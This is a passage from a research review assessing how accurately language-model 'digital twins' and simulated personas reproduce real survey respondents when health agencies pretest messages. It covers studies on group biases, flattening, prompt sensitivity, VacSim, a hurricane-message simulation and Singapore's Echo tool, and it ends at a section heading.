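*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four tests run by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. In the first, Verasight gave GPT-4o-mini the traits and party of 1,500 real respondents and had it predict their answers to three questions. The model missed the president's overall approval rating by only about four points, but its errors averaged roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 points in some small subgroups. Part of the 30-point error may be noise in the human survey results, which are less reliable for small subgroups.

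A later test used GPT-5.2 and 52 questions, most of them non-political and some about health care. The average error was 14.5 percentage points per answer option. The questions had about six options each, so people chose the average option about 17 percent of the time, and the error was nearly as large as the figure being estimated.

For the fourth test, the firm tried to build the best simulation it could. It drew 1,000 adults from census records and used 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. It then had GPT-5.4 give a probability for every answer to 16 political questions. The average error fell to 6.6 points. The simulation was off by 2.1 points on presidential approval, about as much as a repeat poll might be, but by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. A new health message is more like the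 Venezuela question, because nobody has polled people about it before.

Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had come from sampling, a tenfold increase would have cut it to about 2.2 points. A vendor that advertises thousands of simulated respondents therefore offers very little extra accuracy.

Real polls make substantial errors too. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated results with polling averages in 14 of the November races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for the polls. With only 14 races, some of that difference could be chance.

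### Differences between groups

A simulation's errors can be larger within groups than overall. Verasight's best simulation was off by an average of 6.6 points overall, but by 7.6 to 9.6 points within education groups, 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. It made Republicans too liberal and Democrats too conservative, and these errors partly canceled out in the overall average.

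Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups, while Verasight's simulation made the parties too similar. Ratto's *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (2026), which compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on subjects including health, employment and crime, suggests that both can happen. Whether the models shrank or exaggerated differences depended on the subject, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. In American data, *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models kept the differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. An agency therefore can't correct a simulation by shrinking or stretching all its group differences by the same amount.

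Ratto also compared the models with a simple alternative, giving every group the survey's overall average, and found the models less accurate for specific groups. A model can do worse than the average even when it correctly predicts that a group is above or below it. Suppose 60 percent of a county's residents trust their pharmacist, but only 52 percent of those without work do. Using the overall figure for that group gives an error of 8 points. A model that correctly predicts lower trust but puts it at 40 percent is off by 12. The comparison favors the average a little, because an agency without a survey wouldn't know it, but it shows that asking a model for a specific group's answers can make the estimate worse.

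The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions they also erased differences in access to services. In the invented county's test of its flu reminder, simulated residents without a car might rate "walk in any day before 6 pm" as convenient as everyone else does. The department would then rewrite the text when it needs a mobile clinic.

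### Four ways to misrepresent a group

Models learn from text, and some people write very little. A retired farm worker who left school at twelve and hears health news from her daughter has probably written almost nothing that ended up in a model's training data. A model prompted to simulate her draws on what other people have written, and adding "rural" or "left school at 12" to the profile can't supply experiences that the training data lack. This is one likely reason for the pattern Ratto found by education and income.

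Doctors, journalists and charities write about poor patients, and a model may reproduce their views instead of the patients' own. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call this misportrayal in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They argue that online text rarely records who wrote it, so a prompt that names a group may produce what outsiders imagine its members would say. For example, news stories about migrants often mention fear of the authorities, so simulated migrants might all object to a vaccination message for that reason, while real migrants might mostly want to know whether the pharmacy is open after their shift.

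Flattening means making the members of a group answer more alike than they really do. Suppose 65 percent of a group would accept a free flu shot. A model that always gives the most likely answer will predict that all of them would. Models don't always do this, but they tend to. In Verasight's first test, simulated respondents almost never answered "don't know" to an unfamiliar question about zoning. In the flu shot example, flattening removes the 35 percent who would refuse, and they are the most useful respondents for an agency looking for objections.

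Models can also exaggerate the effect of demographic traits. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, researchers changed one demographic field at a time in the profiles and found that each field affected the models' answers, producing differences that human data did not support. Including someone's religion in a prompt may therefore change the model's answer even when religion makes no difference to how people answer the question.

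Flattening and excessive reliance on traits often occur together. The figures from Suchecki and Florès given earlier imply that the profile accounts for about 82 percent of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 19 percent among people. The 82 percent figure assumes that the small variation they found between repeated runs also applies to that model. When the profile accounts for so much of the variation, simulated groups look very different from each other, while the members of each group look almost identical, which fits the pattern Pew found.

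### More information about each person

A digital twin might avoid these problems because its prompt contains much more than a few traits. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, whose 19 studies produced the average correlation of 0.2 mentioned earlier. They gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions about traits, personality, thinking skills and economic choices. They then asked 1,784 of the real people and their twins new questions covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

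The table compares the twins with simpler methods. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the simulated and real answers, where distance is measured as a share of the scale. The correlation shows how well a method distinguishes one person from another.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
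| Model with 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin with 500+ answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were 75 percent accurate, while random answers would score 63 percent. Compared with 14 traits, the 500 answers made the twins somewhat better at distinguishing people but barely more accurate. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer from about ten real people would be similarly accurate. This overstates the twins' accuracy because it uses the square of their average error, which is lower than the average squared error when a few errors are large.

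Even with the extra information, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also relied heavily on demographics. Their answers were closer to those of models given only 14 traits (a difference of 0.13 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.25). They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call these three distortions insufficient individuation, stereotyping and representation bias.

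The twins' answers also showed what Peng and colleagues call ideological biases. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, more willingness to pay taxes for better health care, and less worry about technology. A health agency that asks them about a vaccination app could easily overestimate how many people would accept it.

The twins were also "hyper-rational". They tended to answer every question that had a correct answer correctly, and they did better than people on tests of reasoning. This makes them little help in finding out whether a leaflet is confusing. If a twin can already say which foods count as hot, its feedback may not show that a food-safety brochure leaves this out.

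The twins were worse at distinguishing people on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and they seemed biased toward that answer. Many health questions are like this, such as whether someone smokes or has skipped a vaccine.

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek did no better overall. Part of the difficulty is the task itself, since even a standard statistical model trained on 650 people's answers to each question reached a correlation below 0.29. That model needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins. The twins therefore provide real information about who is likely to agree or disagree before anyone has been asked the new question.

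### Vaccination decisions by race and income

Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, compared the answers of four small open models with survey responses from a national panel, the Understanding America Study. During the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, panel members had said how likely they were to get vaccinated once a vaccine was available. The researchers asked the models the same question, using prompts that described a person's age, gender, income, race, education and level of worry, along with events in one of four periods of 2020.

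The share of real respondents who said they would not get vaccinated was about 25 percent early in the year, above 40 percent in the summer and slightly below 40 percent at the end. Llama 3's estimates were closest in the first two periods, Gemma 2's in the third and Ministral's in the fourth. An agency that chose a model by its early results would have picked Llama 3, which then underestimated refusal for the rest of the year.

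The paper confusingly defines "vaccine acceptance" as the share who would *not* get vaccinated, so the higher acceptance it reports among Black respondents means that a larger share of them refused than of white and Asian respondents. Llama, Ministral and Galactica largely failed to reproduce this difference and gave similar figures for every race. Gemma 2 correctly put refusal highest among Black people, at over 70 percent, but understated the gap between groups. A health department relying on Llama would have seen no reason to ask Black residents about their concerns.

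The next table divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, so 1 means that a model gave all groups the same rate.

| Model | Race | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Ministral | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Galactica | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Every model's answers differed more by income and education than by race. In Gemma's answers, the rate was about 16 times as high in one education group as in another. Income and education do affect vaccination, but Khaokaew and colleagues judge that differences this large don't match real trends.

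They also treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of fair treatment, which would make Galactica the fairest model. This is the wrong standard for a pretest. If one group really is more distrustful, a model that gives every group the same answer hides the people the campaign most needs to hear from. These models are old and small, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but any check that rewards similar answers across groups would have the same problem.

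### Reading a hospital document

*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (October 2026) tested newer models on comprehension, the first thing a pretest has to establish. Ninety-nine people from an online panel each read three of four hospital discharge summaries. They answered eight questions about the contents and two about how clear and difficult the summary was. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were given persona prompts and answered the same questions.

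Sonnet produced the clearest case of misportrayal. On the questions about clarity and difficulty, its most common answer differed from that of real readers by an average of 1.63 steps for people without a college degree and 0.75 steps for people with one. Two random halves of the real group without a degree differed by 0.38 steps. Sonnet's simulated readers without a degree rated the summaries as harder to follow than their real counterparts did. The real readers most often called three of the four summaries "very clear."

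People may call a document clear and still misunderstand it, so Sonnet's more negative answers about clarity could be closer to the truth than the readers' own opinions. But on several questions about what three of the summaries contained, such as the patient's diagnosis or medications, Sonnet's simulated readers almost always reported finding the information, while between 54 and 87 percent of real readers answered that the summary didn't provide it. A hospital that relied on the simulation would have expected less educated patients to complain about the writing, and wouldn't have learned that patients of all kinds couldn't find some of the information.

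Sonnet always chose "all of the above" when asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor, while real readers split almost evenly between fever, chest pain and shortness of breath. A pretest needs to catch the readers' mistake, because a patient who remembers only the fever may stay home with chest pain.

The evidence on education is weaker for the other models. When compared on the full spread of answers instead of the most common one, all three gave answers slightly closer to those of the less educated readers on clarity and difficulty. The comparison also uses only eight questions, two for each summary. Of the 99 participants, one was 65 or older, five were Hispanic and three were Asian, so the study can't show how well the models simulate older or most minority patients.

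Simulation worked best for groups whose members already gave similar answers, and the researchers conclude that it is "most reliable where it is least necessary." Flattening would produce this pattern, since one typical answer can represent a group in which nearly everyone agrees. When readers differed in how clear they found a summary, the models kept to one or two neighboring answers. For one long and difficult summary, 23 percent of the human answers about clarity and difficulty fell on two options that neither model in a follow-up test ever chose, even when the researchers asked them to reason first.

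### A message that fails in 8 percent of the audience

Suppose the invented county adds "Please bring a photo ID" to its flu reminder. Of its 10,000 unvaccinated older residents, 800 are migrants who worry that the pharmacy will pass their details to immigration authorities. Without any message, 40 percent of these migrants and 40 percent of the other 9,200 residents would say they plan to get the shot. The table shows the percentages after people read the draft.

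| | Other residents (92%) | Migrants (8%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers without the message | 40 | 40 | 40.0 |
| Real answers with the message | 46 | 25 | 44.3 |
| Simulated answers with the message | 46 | 44 | 45.8 |

The message appears to work, because intentions rise by 4.3 points overall. But the county has gained 552 residents who plan to get the shot and lost 120 among the migrants. Even if every migrant refused, the total would be 42.3 percent, which is higher than without the message, so the message would still appear to work.

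The simulated audience makes the problem harder to see. It overestimates the migrants' intentions by 19 points, but this changes the total by only 0.08 × 19, or 1.5 points. If the county later surveyed real residents and compared only the overall results, it would conclude that the simulation was very accurate. If the model also underestimated other residents' intentions by about 1.7 points, the errors would cancel and the simulated total would match the real one.

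Breaking down the simulated results by group wouldn't help either, because the simulated migrants' responses to the message are favorable. Adding more simulated respondents would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

Testing with real people could also miss the problem. A focus group of ten randomly chosen residents has a 43 percent chance of including no migrants. If the county surveyed two groups of 300 people and showed the draft to only one, each group would include about 24 migrants. The 15-point drop among migrants would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so an analyst might reasonably dismiss it as chance. The county would need about 150 migrants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

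But the county doesn't have to measure the drop to learn that the ID is a problem. If three in ten migrants would mention it in a conversation, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten migrants interviewed would bring it up. The county could then remove the sentence about the ID, or explain that the pharmacy doesn't keep it.

### Do real panels do any better?

Supporters of simulation can fairly point out that ordinary surveys often represent the same groups poorly. In August 2026, 92 percent of the people whom Pew asked to complete a survey did so, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who never joined the panel or later left it, was 3 percent (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). A national survey of 1,031 adults in March 2026 included only 26 interviews in Spanish (Pew Research Center, *SSRS Opinion Panel Omnibus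 methodology*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) notes in the sampling tables for another national survey that its estimates for Asian adults represent English speakers only.

Cheap online panels also include bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing them generally improves the data, but that no single method reliably solves the problem. Bogus answers distort results most for small groups. Suppose 30 of 1,000 panelists tick boxes at random, and half of them tick "I use a wheelchair." If 2 percent of the other 970 really do, the survey will have 19 genuine wheelchair users and 15 false ones. An agency could hardly learn from that sample whether wheelchair users can use its clinic directions.

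A simulation, by contrast, can include 300 wheelchair users or Spanish speakers as easily as 300 of anyone else. If the simulated answers were even roughly right, this would help agencies that currently ask nobody from these groups. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that subgroup analysis, which they note is often cited as a strength of simulated respondents, was a weakness. Results were also highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

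A small human sample can also be as accurate as a simulation. On a yes-or-no question that divides a group evenly, the share among 25 randomly chosen members will be off by about 8 points on average. Verasight's best simulation was mostly off by 7 to 9 points for racial and age groups, so it was about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people. Its first simulation was off by about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents, which made it about as accurate as a sample of seven. The 26 Spanish-language interviews are therefore a poor basis for a national estimate, but they may still be as useful as thousands of simulated interviews.

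This calculation favors the human sample because it assumes a random draw from the group. People who join panels may be easier to reach and more trusting of institutions than those who don't. Simulations have the same problem, since developers usually take the profiles or attitudes from the same kinds of surveys. In its best simulation, Verasight took traits from the census but attitudes from its own panel. The company also limited the simulated population to adult citizens, which excluded migrants without citizenship.

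Simulations of the missing groups are also hard to check. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides code and data that let teams compare a model with two large social surveys before relying on it, but this helps only with groups that those surveys reach in sufficient numbers. Ratto's comparison covered sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The 14 traits in the study by Peng and colleagues included citizenship but not disability or main language. According to the discharge-summary study, its results may not apply to documents in other languages. An agency therefore can't use these comparisons to check whether a simulated deaf reader or a simulated reader of a Spanish leaflet resembles a real one.

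A simulation may still turn up useful objections from such groups, but a lack of objections doesn't mean that the message suits them.

### Repairing models with survey data

Developers can give a model more human data about the groups it gets wrong. Verasight tried adding voting history and an attitude question and using a newer model, which improved some estimates and worsened others. The 15,000 interviews behind its best simulation helped more with political questions, but collecting that many on the company's panel would cost an outside buyer about $65,000 to $70,000. At that price, simulation is no longer a cheap way to include groups that an agency can't afford to survey. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier answers, but it didn't beat the ordinary version.

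A flu vaccination study came closer to what a health agency would need. In *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026) used FluPaths, a panel survey of Americans on flu and vaccination with eight waves between 2016 and 2020. They sorted respondents into groups with broadly positive or negative attitudes to vaccination, then used these groups in the prompts for several models. The simulated records generally matched how common each trait, belief and behavior was in the survey. They were less accurate on how these occurred together in the same person, and a separate program could still distinguish simulated records from real ones.

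A simulation can match the overall percentages in a survey and still lead an agency to the wrong message, because it can get wrong which beliefs and behaviors occur in the same people. Suppose 40 percent of residents think flu is harmless and 40 percent skip the vaccine. If these are the same people, a message about the dangers of flu addresses the reason they skip it. If the belief and the behavior are unrelated, only 16 percent of residents both think flu is harmless and skip the vaccine, and most of those who skip it have some other reason. The risk is greater for a small group, since its particular combination of beliefs and circumstances has little effect on the overall percentages.

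*Necessary for What?* proposes a more limited remedy. A survey organization can take questions it has already asked real people, have the model answer them with and without personal details, and see which estimates the details improve. An agency might find that adding age and income improves its overall estimate but worsens comparisons between ethnic groups. It could then use the simulation for the overall figure and survey members of those groups directly.

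## Simulations used without a human comparison

Some published simulations and several tools already in use include no comparison with real people's responses to the same message. Their results may still be right, but an agency can't tell how often they are, and a detailed simulation can look more reliable than it is.

### A simulated society and vaccine hesitancy

*Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes VacSim, a society of 100 agents, or simulated respondents, that remember what they read and influence each other. The team used it to compare policies for reducing vaccine hesitancy rather than message wordings, but the agents read about each policy in a short text, much as they would read a message.

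According to the paper's summary, the agents' traits come from census data, but the methods section gives a different source, a survey with 13 million American responses from 2021 and early 2022. The team sampled each trait from the survey's overall percentages, which loses the links between traits.

In each simulated week, an agent reads three news items, the policy, the current rate of Covid-19 emergency visits and three posts by other agents. It then writes a post and says whether it would get vaccinated, on a four-point scale from "No, definitely not" to "Yes, definitely." The two "no" answers count as hesitant. Between weeks the agent keeps only its persona and the five most memorable lessons from its reading. The policies are cash payments, community ambassadors and mandates, each in a weak and a strong version (for example, payments of $10 and $50). Attitudes changed sharply at the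 start of early test runs, so the team added a five-week warm-up before introducing any policy.

The team also adjusted the agents' answers so that hesitancy after the warm-up would match the real starting level of 45 percent. Each agent gives a probability for each of the four answers, *p*₁ to *p*₄, and the program replaces each probability with

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / [*p*₁^(1/*T*) + … + *p*₄^(1/*T*)].

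The temperature, *T*, controls how random an agent's answers are, with higher values making them more random. If an agent gives the four answers probabilities of 10, 10, 35 and 45 percent with *T* at 1, its chance of a hesitant answer is 20 percent. That chance falls to 6 percent with *T* at 0.5 and rises to 33 percent with *T* at 2. At very high temperatures each answer has a probability of about 25 percent, so about half of all answers are hesitant. The real figure, 45 percent, is so close to half that a model whose agents nearly all favor vaccination can match it only if they answer almost at random. Hou and colleagues suspect that high temperatures made some agents answer out of character.

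The team ran three checks on the society as a whole and one on individual agents:

| Check | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitancy starts near the real 45 percent | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Phi (off by 0.6 points) | Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini (off by more than 20 points) |
| Strong policies reduce hesitancy more than weak ones | Llama 3, an uncensored Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and Phi, for which some policies increased hesitancy |
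| Favorable news reduces hesitancy and critical news raises it | All | None |
| Agents' answers fit their personas and memories, as graded by GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Several others, on attitudes |

Only the check on initial hesitancy uses human data, and the team tuned the models to pass it. The policy check assumes that stronger incentives work better. In the Ghanaian vaccination trial, villagers offered 60 cedis got vaccinated less often than those offered 20, so a model that reproduced that result would have failed the policy check.

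Hou and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 for 35 weeks and compared the simulated curves with real hesitancy. The closest curve was off by 2.82 points on average. The team had matched the starting level to the real one and could pick the best curve only by looking at the real data, so this was not a forecast. Each curve also assumed a single strong policy, while real governments used several at once, so a close fit doesn't show that the simulation got that policy's effect right.

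Finally, 18 university researchers ranked the six policies. Llama 3.1 put 13 of the 15 possible pairs in the same order as the researchers did. The paper calls this agreement significant, but its p-value of 0.056 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence of accuracy, because experts forecast the results of the vaccination megastudies badly. The paper warns against treating the simulation as definitive policy guidance.

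### Hurricane messages in a simulated Miami

Walling, Desens and colleagues (2026), from the research organization MITRE, tested actual message wordings in *Digital twin simulations of theory-driven crisis messaging during hurricane evacuations*. Their "digital twin" simulates Miami-Dade County, Florida, including its flood zones, roads and shelters. They populated it with about 220 agents whose age, income and other traits matched local statistics.

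The team based the wordings on two theories. According to the extended parallel process model, people protect themselves when they believe both that a threat is serious and that they can do something about it. In this model, fear without that confidence, known as efficacy, leads to denial or avoidance. The theory of planned behavior adds social norms, meaning what people think others do and expect of them. The team wrote three messages for each of five combinations of these elements, plus a control message that only announced a hurricane watch.

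The study had a within-subjects design, in which the same agents received every message. The researchers erased the agents' memory between messages so that one message could not influence the response to the next.

| Message | Agents who evacuated, by message | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Fear | 0.9%, 0.9%, 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Efficacy | 1.4%, 1.4%, 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Norms | 0.9%, 0.9%, 0.9% | 0.9% |
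| Fear and efficacy | 11.7%, 19.8%, 5.4% | 12.3% |
| Fear, efficacy and norms | 12.6%, 21.6%, 11.8% | 15.4% |

The most successful message said that the storm was "unlike anything we have seen in years," that evacuation routes were clear and that the community was counting on everyone to act quickly. Messages with all three elements did best on average, but their lead over those with only fear and efficacy was too small to rule out chance.

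### Getting a theory back

The researchers decided beforehand which beliefs each message would strengthen, without having a language model read the messages, and the program raised those beliefs in every agent. It then added up each agent's perceived threat, efficacy and norms, subtracted obstacles such as having no car, and had the agent evacuate if the total was high enough. The researchers took the relative weights from earlier research, giving threat and efficacy more influence than norms, and did not fit them to records of real evacuations.

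An example with invented numbers shows how such a program produces its winner. Suppose an agent leaves when its total exceeds 1, and a message can add 0.6 for fear, 0.6 for efficacy and 0.2 for norms. No single element is enough, but fear and efficacy together give 1.2, so an agent without obstacles leaves. An agent with obstacles worth 0.3 stays, because its total is only 0.9, but leaves if the message also includes norms, which raises the total to 1.1. The assumed numbers therefore determine, before anyone runs the simulation, that the message with all three elements comes first and the one with fear and efficacy comes second.

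Walling and colleagues suggest that larger samples could settle whether norms help. More agents would show more precisely what the chosen weights imply, but would provide no information about Miami residents. The advice to combine a warning with clear steps may well be right, since the paper cites decades of research with people supporting it. But the simulation incorporates that idea from the research, so its result isn't additional evidence.

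Differences between individual wordings deserve even less trust. Among the messages combining fear and efficacy, one that told people to "follow the evacuation guidance" moved 19.8 percent of agents, while one that promised safety "in a designated shelter" moved 5.4 percent. Since the program did not process the wording, this gap must come from the researchers' coding or other simulation settings. An emergency planner who relied on it might remove the mention of a shelter, although, according to the paper, leaving out concrete resources makes people less likely to comply.

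A language model can also reproduce a theory less visibly. Its training data include textbooks and articles about persuasion, so a simulated resident might respond to a message as persuasion theory predicts. Prompts can introduce theory too. Hou and colleagues gave their agents explanations of vaccine hesitancy from the public health literature, then found that distrust of institutions was one of the main barriers. A real population might report the same barrier, or the model could be paraphrasing its prompts or training data.

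One way to separate these possibilities is to test a model on cases where the accepted view was wrong. For example, experts expected free rides to the pharmacy to increase booster vaccinations, but the rides did not. The model's training data must not include the results of the cases used.

### When the wording of the prompt changes the answer

A pretest's result can also depend on how the agency describes its simulated residents. Harada (2026), in *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash descriptions of fictional people and their symptoms. The model chose what each person would do from ten options, ranging from resting at home to calling an ambulance. One version of the prompt described the person in a short paragraph, and the other listed the same kind of information as labels and values ("living=alone; budget=tight").

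In a pilot with 40 combinations of person and illness, the two versions always gave the same answer, but the model had processed both in the same batch and could have copied its earlier answers. When Harada ran the versions separately on 24 combinations, their answers differed in 0, 8 and 46 percent of cases in three successive attempts. In a more controlled test with eight to ten repeats, they differed in 79 to 82 percent of cases.

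Much of that disagreement is probably noise, because the model often gave different answers to the same prompt. On average, the most common answer to a prompt accounted for only 37 to 57 percent of the repeats. If a simulated person chooses one option 55 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between two others, two runs of the same prompt will differ about 60 percent of the time. Using the model's most predictable setting made the answers more consistent in three of four comparisons but did not reduce the disagreement between prompts.

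Another test gives clearer evidence that the prompt's wording affects the answers. When Harada made the list version stricter, 10 of the 24 answers changed, all toward less urgent action. The number of simulated people who would visit a clinic fell from five to one. The study has no human answers, so it can't show which version produced more realistic ones.

In the invented county, changing the prompt's format could affect the scores of two flu reminders differently. Suppose "A flu shot is reserved for you" scores 3.9 and "Your free flu shot is ready" scores 3.8 when the prompt describes residents in sentences, but the order reverses when the prompt lists the same facts. The county then has no basis for preferring either draft. It can easily check for this by running each draft separately, several times under each of several prompts. A ranking that holds under every prompt is stable, but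 it may still be wrong.

Changing the model can have the same effect. In VacSim, the same policies could reduce hesitancy with Llama 3.1 and increase it with GPT-4o. Even among Llama models, Llama 3.1 could match the real starting level of hesitancy, while Llama 3.2 missed it by more than 20 points. Llama 3 agreed with the experts on 10 of 15 pairs of policies, compared with 13 for Llama 3.1. So if a vendor replaces the model behind its tool between two pretests, a draft's score may rise even though the draft is no better.

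### Echo in Singapore

Echo, the tool that GovTech Singapore described in September 2026, is the clearest documented example of a public body using simulated readers on its own messages. An officer pastes in a draft announcement, and personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans react to it. Echo also reviews pictures, which is necessary for catching a problem like the one in the British lockdown poster. GovTech compares the process to red teaming in cybersecurity, where a team attacks its own organization's system to find weaknesses before an outsider does.

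Focus-group transcripts often stay with the team that commissioned them. Echo's personas draw on such transcripts, so other officers can also benefit from what participants said. As an example, GovTech's team tested a sample announcement of 2 billion Singapore dollars over three years in extra support for employers who raise low wages. A persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing. Another persona, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change structurally after the three years.

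GovTech points out that these reactions call for different responses. Officers might answer the business owner by explaining more clearly what support employers get and when. The other question concerns the policy itself, so better wording may not be enough. Officers may need to raise that question with colleagues or discuss it in a focus group.

Both questions are sensible, but the example provides little evidence that Echo is accurate. Employers had already raised the business owner's concerns in earlier focus groups, so the persona was at least partly repeating them. This is useful to an officer who has never read the transcripts, but it does not show that Echo can predict a reaction to something new. GovTech's example includes no comparison with real readers of the same announcement. Officers could make that comparison by running Echo before a focus group and counting how many of the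 group's objections appeared in its output.

Simulated answers are easier to check when they are linked to real people's statements. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) warns that personas built from prompts alone often give persuasive answers that nobody can verify. Truss's system, developed at Adobe, retrieves real customers' statements at each turn of a conversation and restricts the persona's answer to that evidence. Staff can then see that somebody said something similar, but that person was usually talking about another product or message, and people who have never taken part in any research are still missing. IPS Commons, a Singaporean commentary site, raises the related concern that communities may be represented by averages instead of their own voices.

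GovTech's rule that personas produce hypotheses and not conclusions fits this evidence. The agency wants officers to go into focus groups with better questions and does not present Echo as a reason to hold fewer focus groups.

### What health bodies and vendors report

The British and American health bodies that describe their use of language models write mostly about drafting and editing. NHS Providers' *Artificial intelligence use in NHS communications* (2025) reports a survey of more than 414 communications staff in Britain's National Health Service, 55 percent of whom used AI tools at work. These staff used the tools to write first drafts, simplify medical language, adapt posts for different platforms and summarize feedback. The report does not list simulated audiences among the main uses. But much of the use was informal and outside any approval process, so a press officer who asked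 a chatbot to react like a worried parent might leave no record of it.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 103 AI projects by the end of 2025. Its SCOUT tool, described in *Sidekick Comms bot Offering User-friendly Tips (SCOUT)*, rewrites web pages in plain language and drafts social media posts, which experts then review. The agency's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* says that health agencies already use language models for communication and for "early-stage research and planning". That phrase could include simulated audiences, but it does not establish that anyone uses them.

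British government communicators have a tool called Assist, which gives instant feedback on drafts and draws on the profession's guidance (*Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)*, 2025). An officer can use this feedback to find where a draft breaks a rule, which is different from simulating how a reader would respond.

*Synthetic Research is Happening*, by the PSC, a consultancy that advises British public services, says that the firm builds personas from transcripts of real interviews. It also warns that the approach carries the most risk for small or hard-to-reach groups, whose members are often vulnerable. The article names no client for this work and gives no results. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments are increasingly using simulated opinion, for example to predict rural voters' reactions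 to climate legislation, but this trade press report does not show that health agencies use it.

When vendors report success, readers often cannot tell what they measured. Real Chemistry's *Using AI to Transform Healthcare Messaging* describes a simulation of health professionals that helped a company choose messages about flu vaccination. The firm says that real physicians chose the same messages "in nearly 90% of cases", but does not say how many physicians or messages it tested, or what counts as a case. If the simulation and the physicians had each picked nine out of ten messages at random, at least eight of their nine choices would have matched, or 89 percent. The physicians' choices also measure preference, and the firm does not report whether the messages affected vaccinations.

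Four Agency's *AI-Assisted Creative Testing* describes a campaign for a food marketing board. Four personas reviewed two concepts, and the agency recommended combining the concepts because younger and older personas preferred different ones. The paper says that strong social media engagement later matched the personas' predictions, but it gives no figures and mentions no other version for comparison. The campaign that ran also mixed the two concepts, rather than using either one as the personas had reviewed it. One client found the personas' comments so familiar that the agency might have taken them from the client's last focus-group report. The resemblance is not surprising, since the agency's method includes giving the model transcripts of past focus groups.

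*Bridging the Gap in Audience Insight*, by the public relations firm Edelman, presents confidential announcements as a key use for simulated personas, because a client can test an embargoed message without showing it to outsiders. But the client also can't check the simulation against real readers until the message is released. A health agency preparing to announce a vaccine recall would face the same problem, but it could save the simulated reactions and compare them with what people say after the announcement.

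## Combining simulated answers with a small human sample

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies an agency can use to combine simulated and human audiences. It can check a model against people on some messages and then trust it on others. It can simulate responses to many drafts and test only the most promising ones on people. Or it can test the same draft on both people and the model and use the human answers to correct the simulated ones, a strategy called calibration. Only calibration comes with a statistical guarantee, and its benefit so far has been small.

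### Trusting a model that was right before

Vendors usually argue that because their model matched people on past messages, it will match them on the next one. Past matches are weak evidence if the results were in the model's training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one of them, the working paper that preceded the *Nature* study, checked predictions for new scenarios.

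A model can predict vaccination rates well and still get an effect wrong, as in the Swedish vaccination trial. Suppose its simulated rates are 2 percentage points too high for residents who read the flu reminder and 2 points too low for those who don't. The errors average zero, but the simulated effect is 4 points too large, which is twice the average effect of the Walmart texts. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model classified items with 90 percent accuracy, but a regression using its labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

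An agency can avoid the training-data problem by choosing the full set of messages in advance. If the invented county has written 40 reminders and will use the model only on those, it can pick 10 at random and test them on people. The model's average error on those 10 is a fair but rough estimate of its error on the other 30, even if some of the reminders were in its training data. The estimate does not apply to reminders written later.

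### Simulating first, then testing on people

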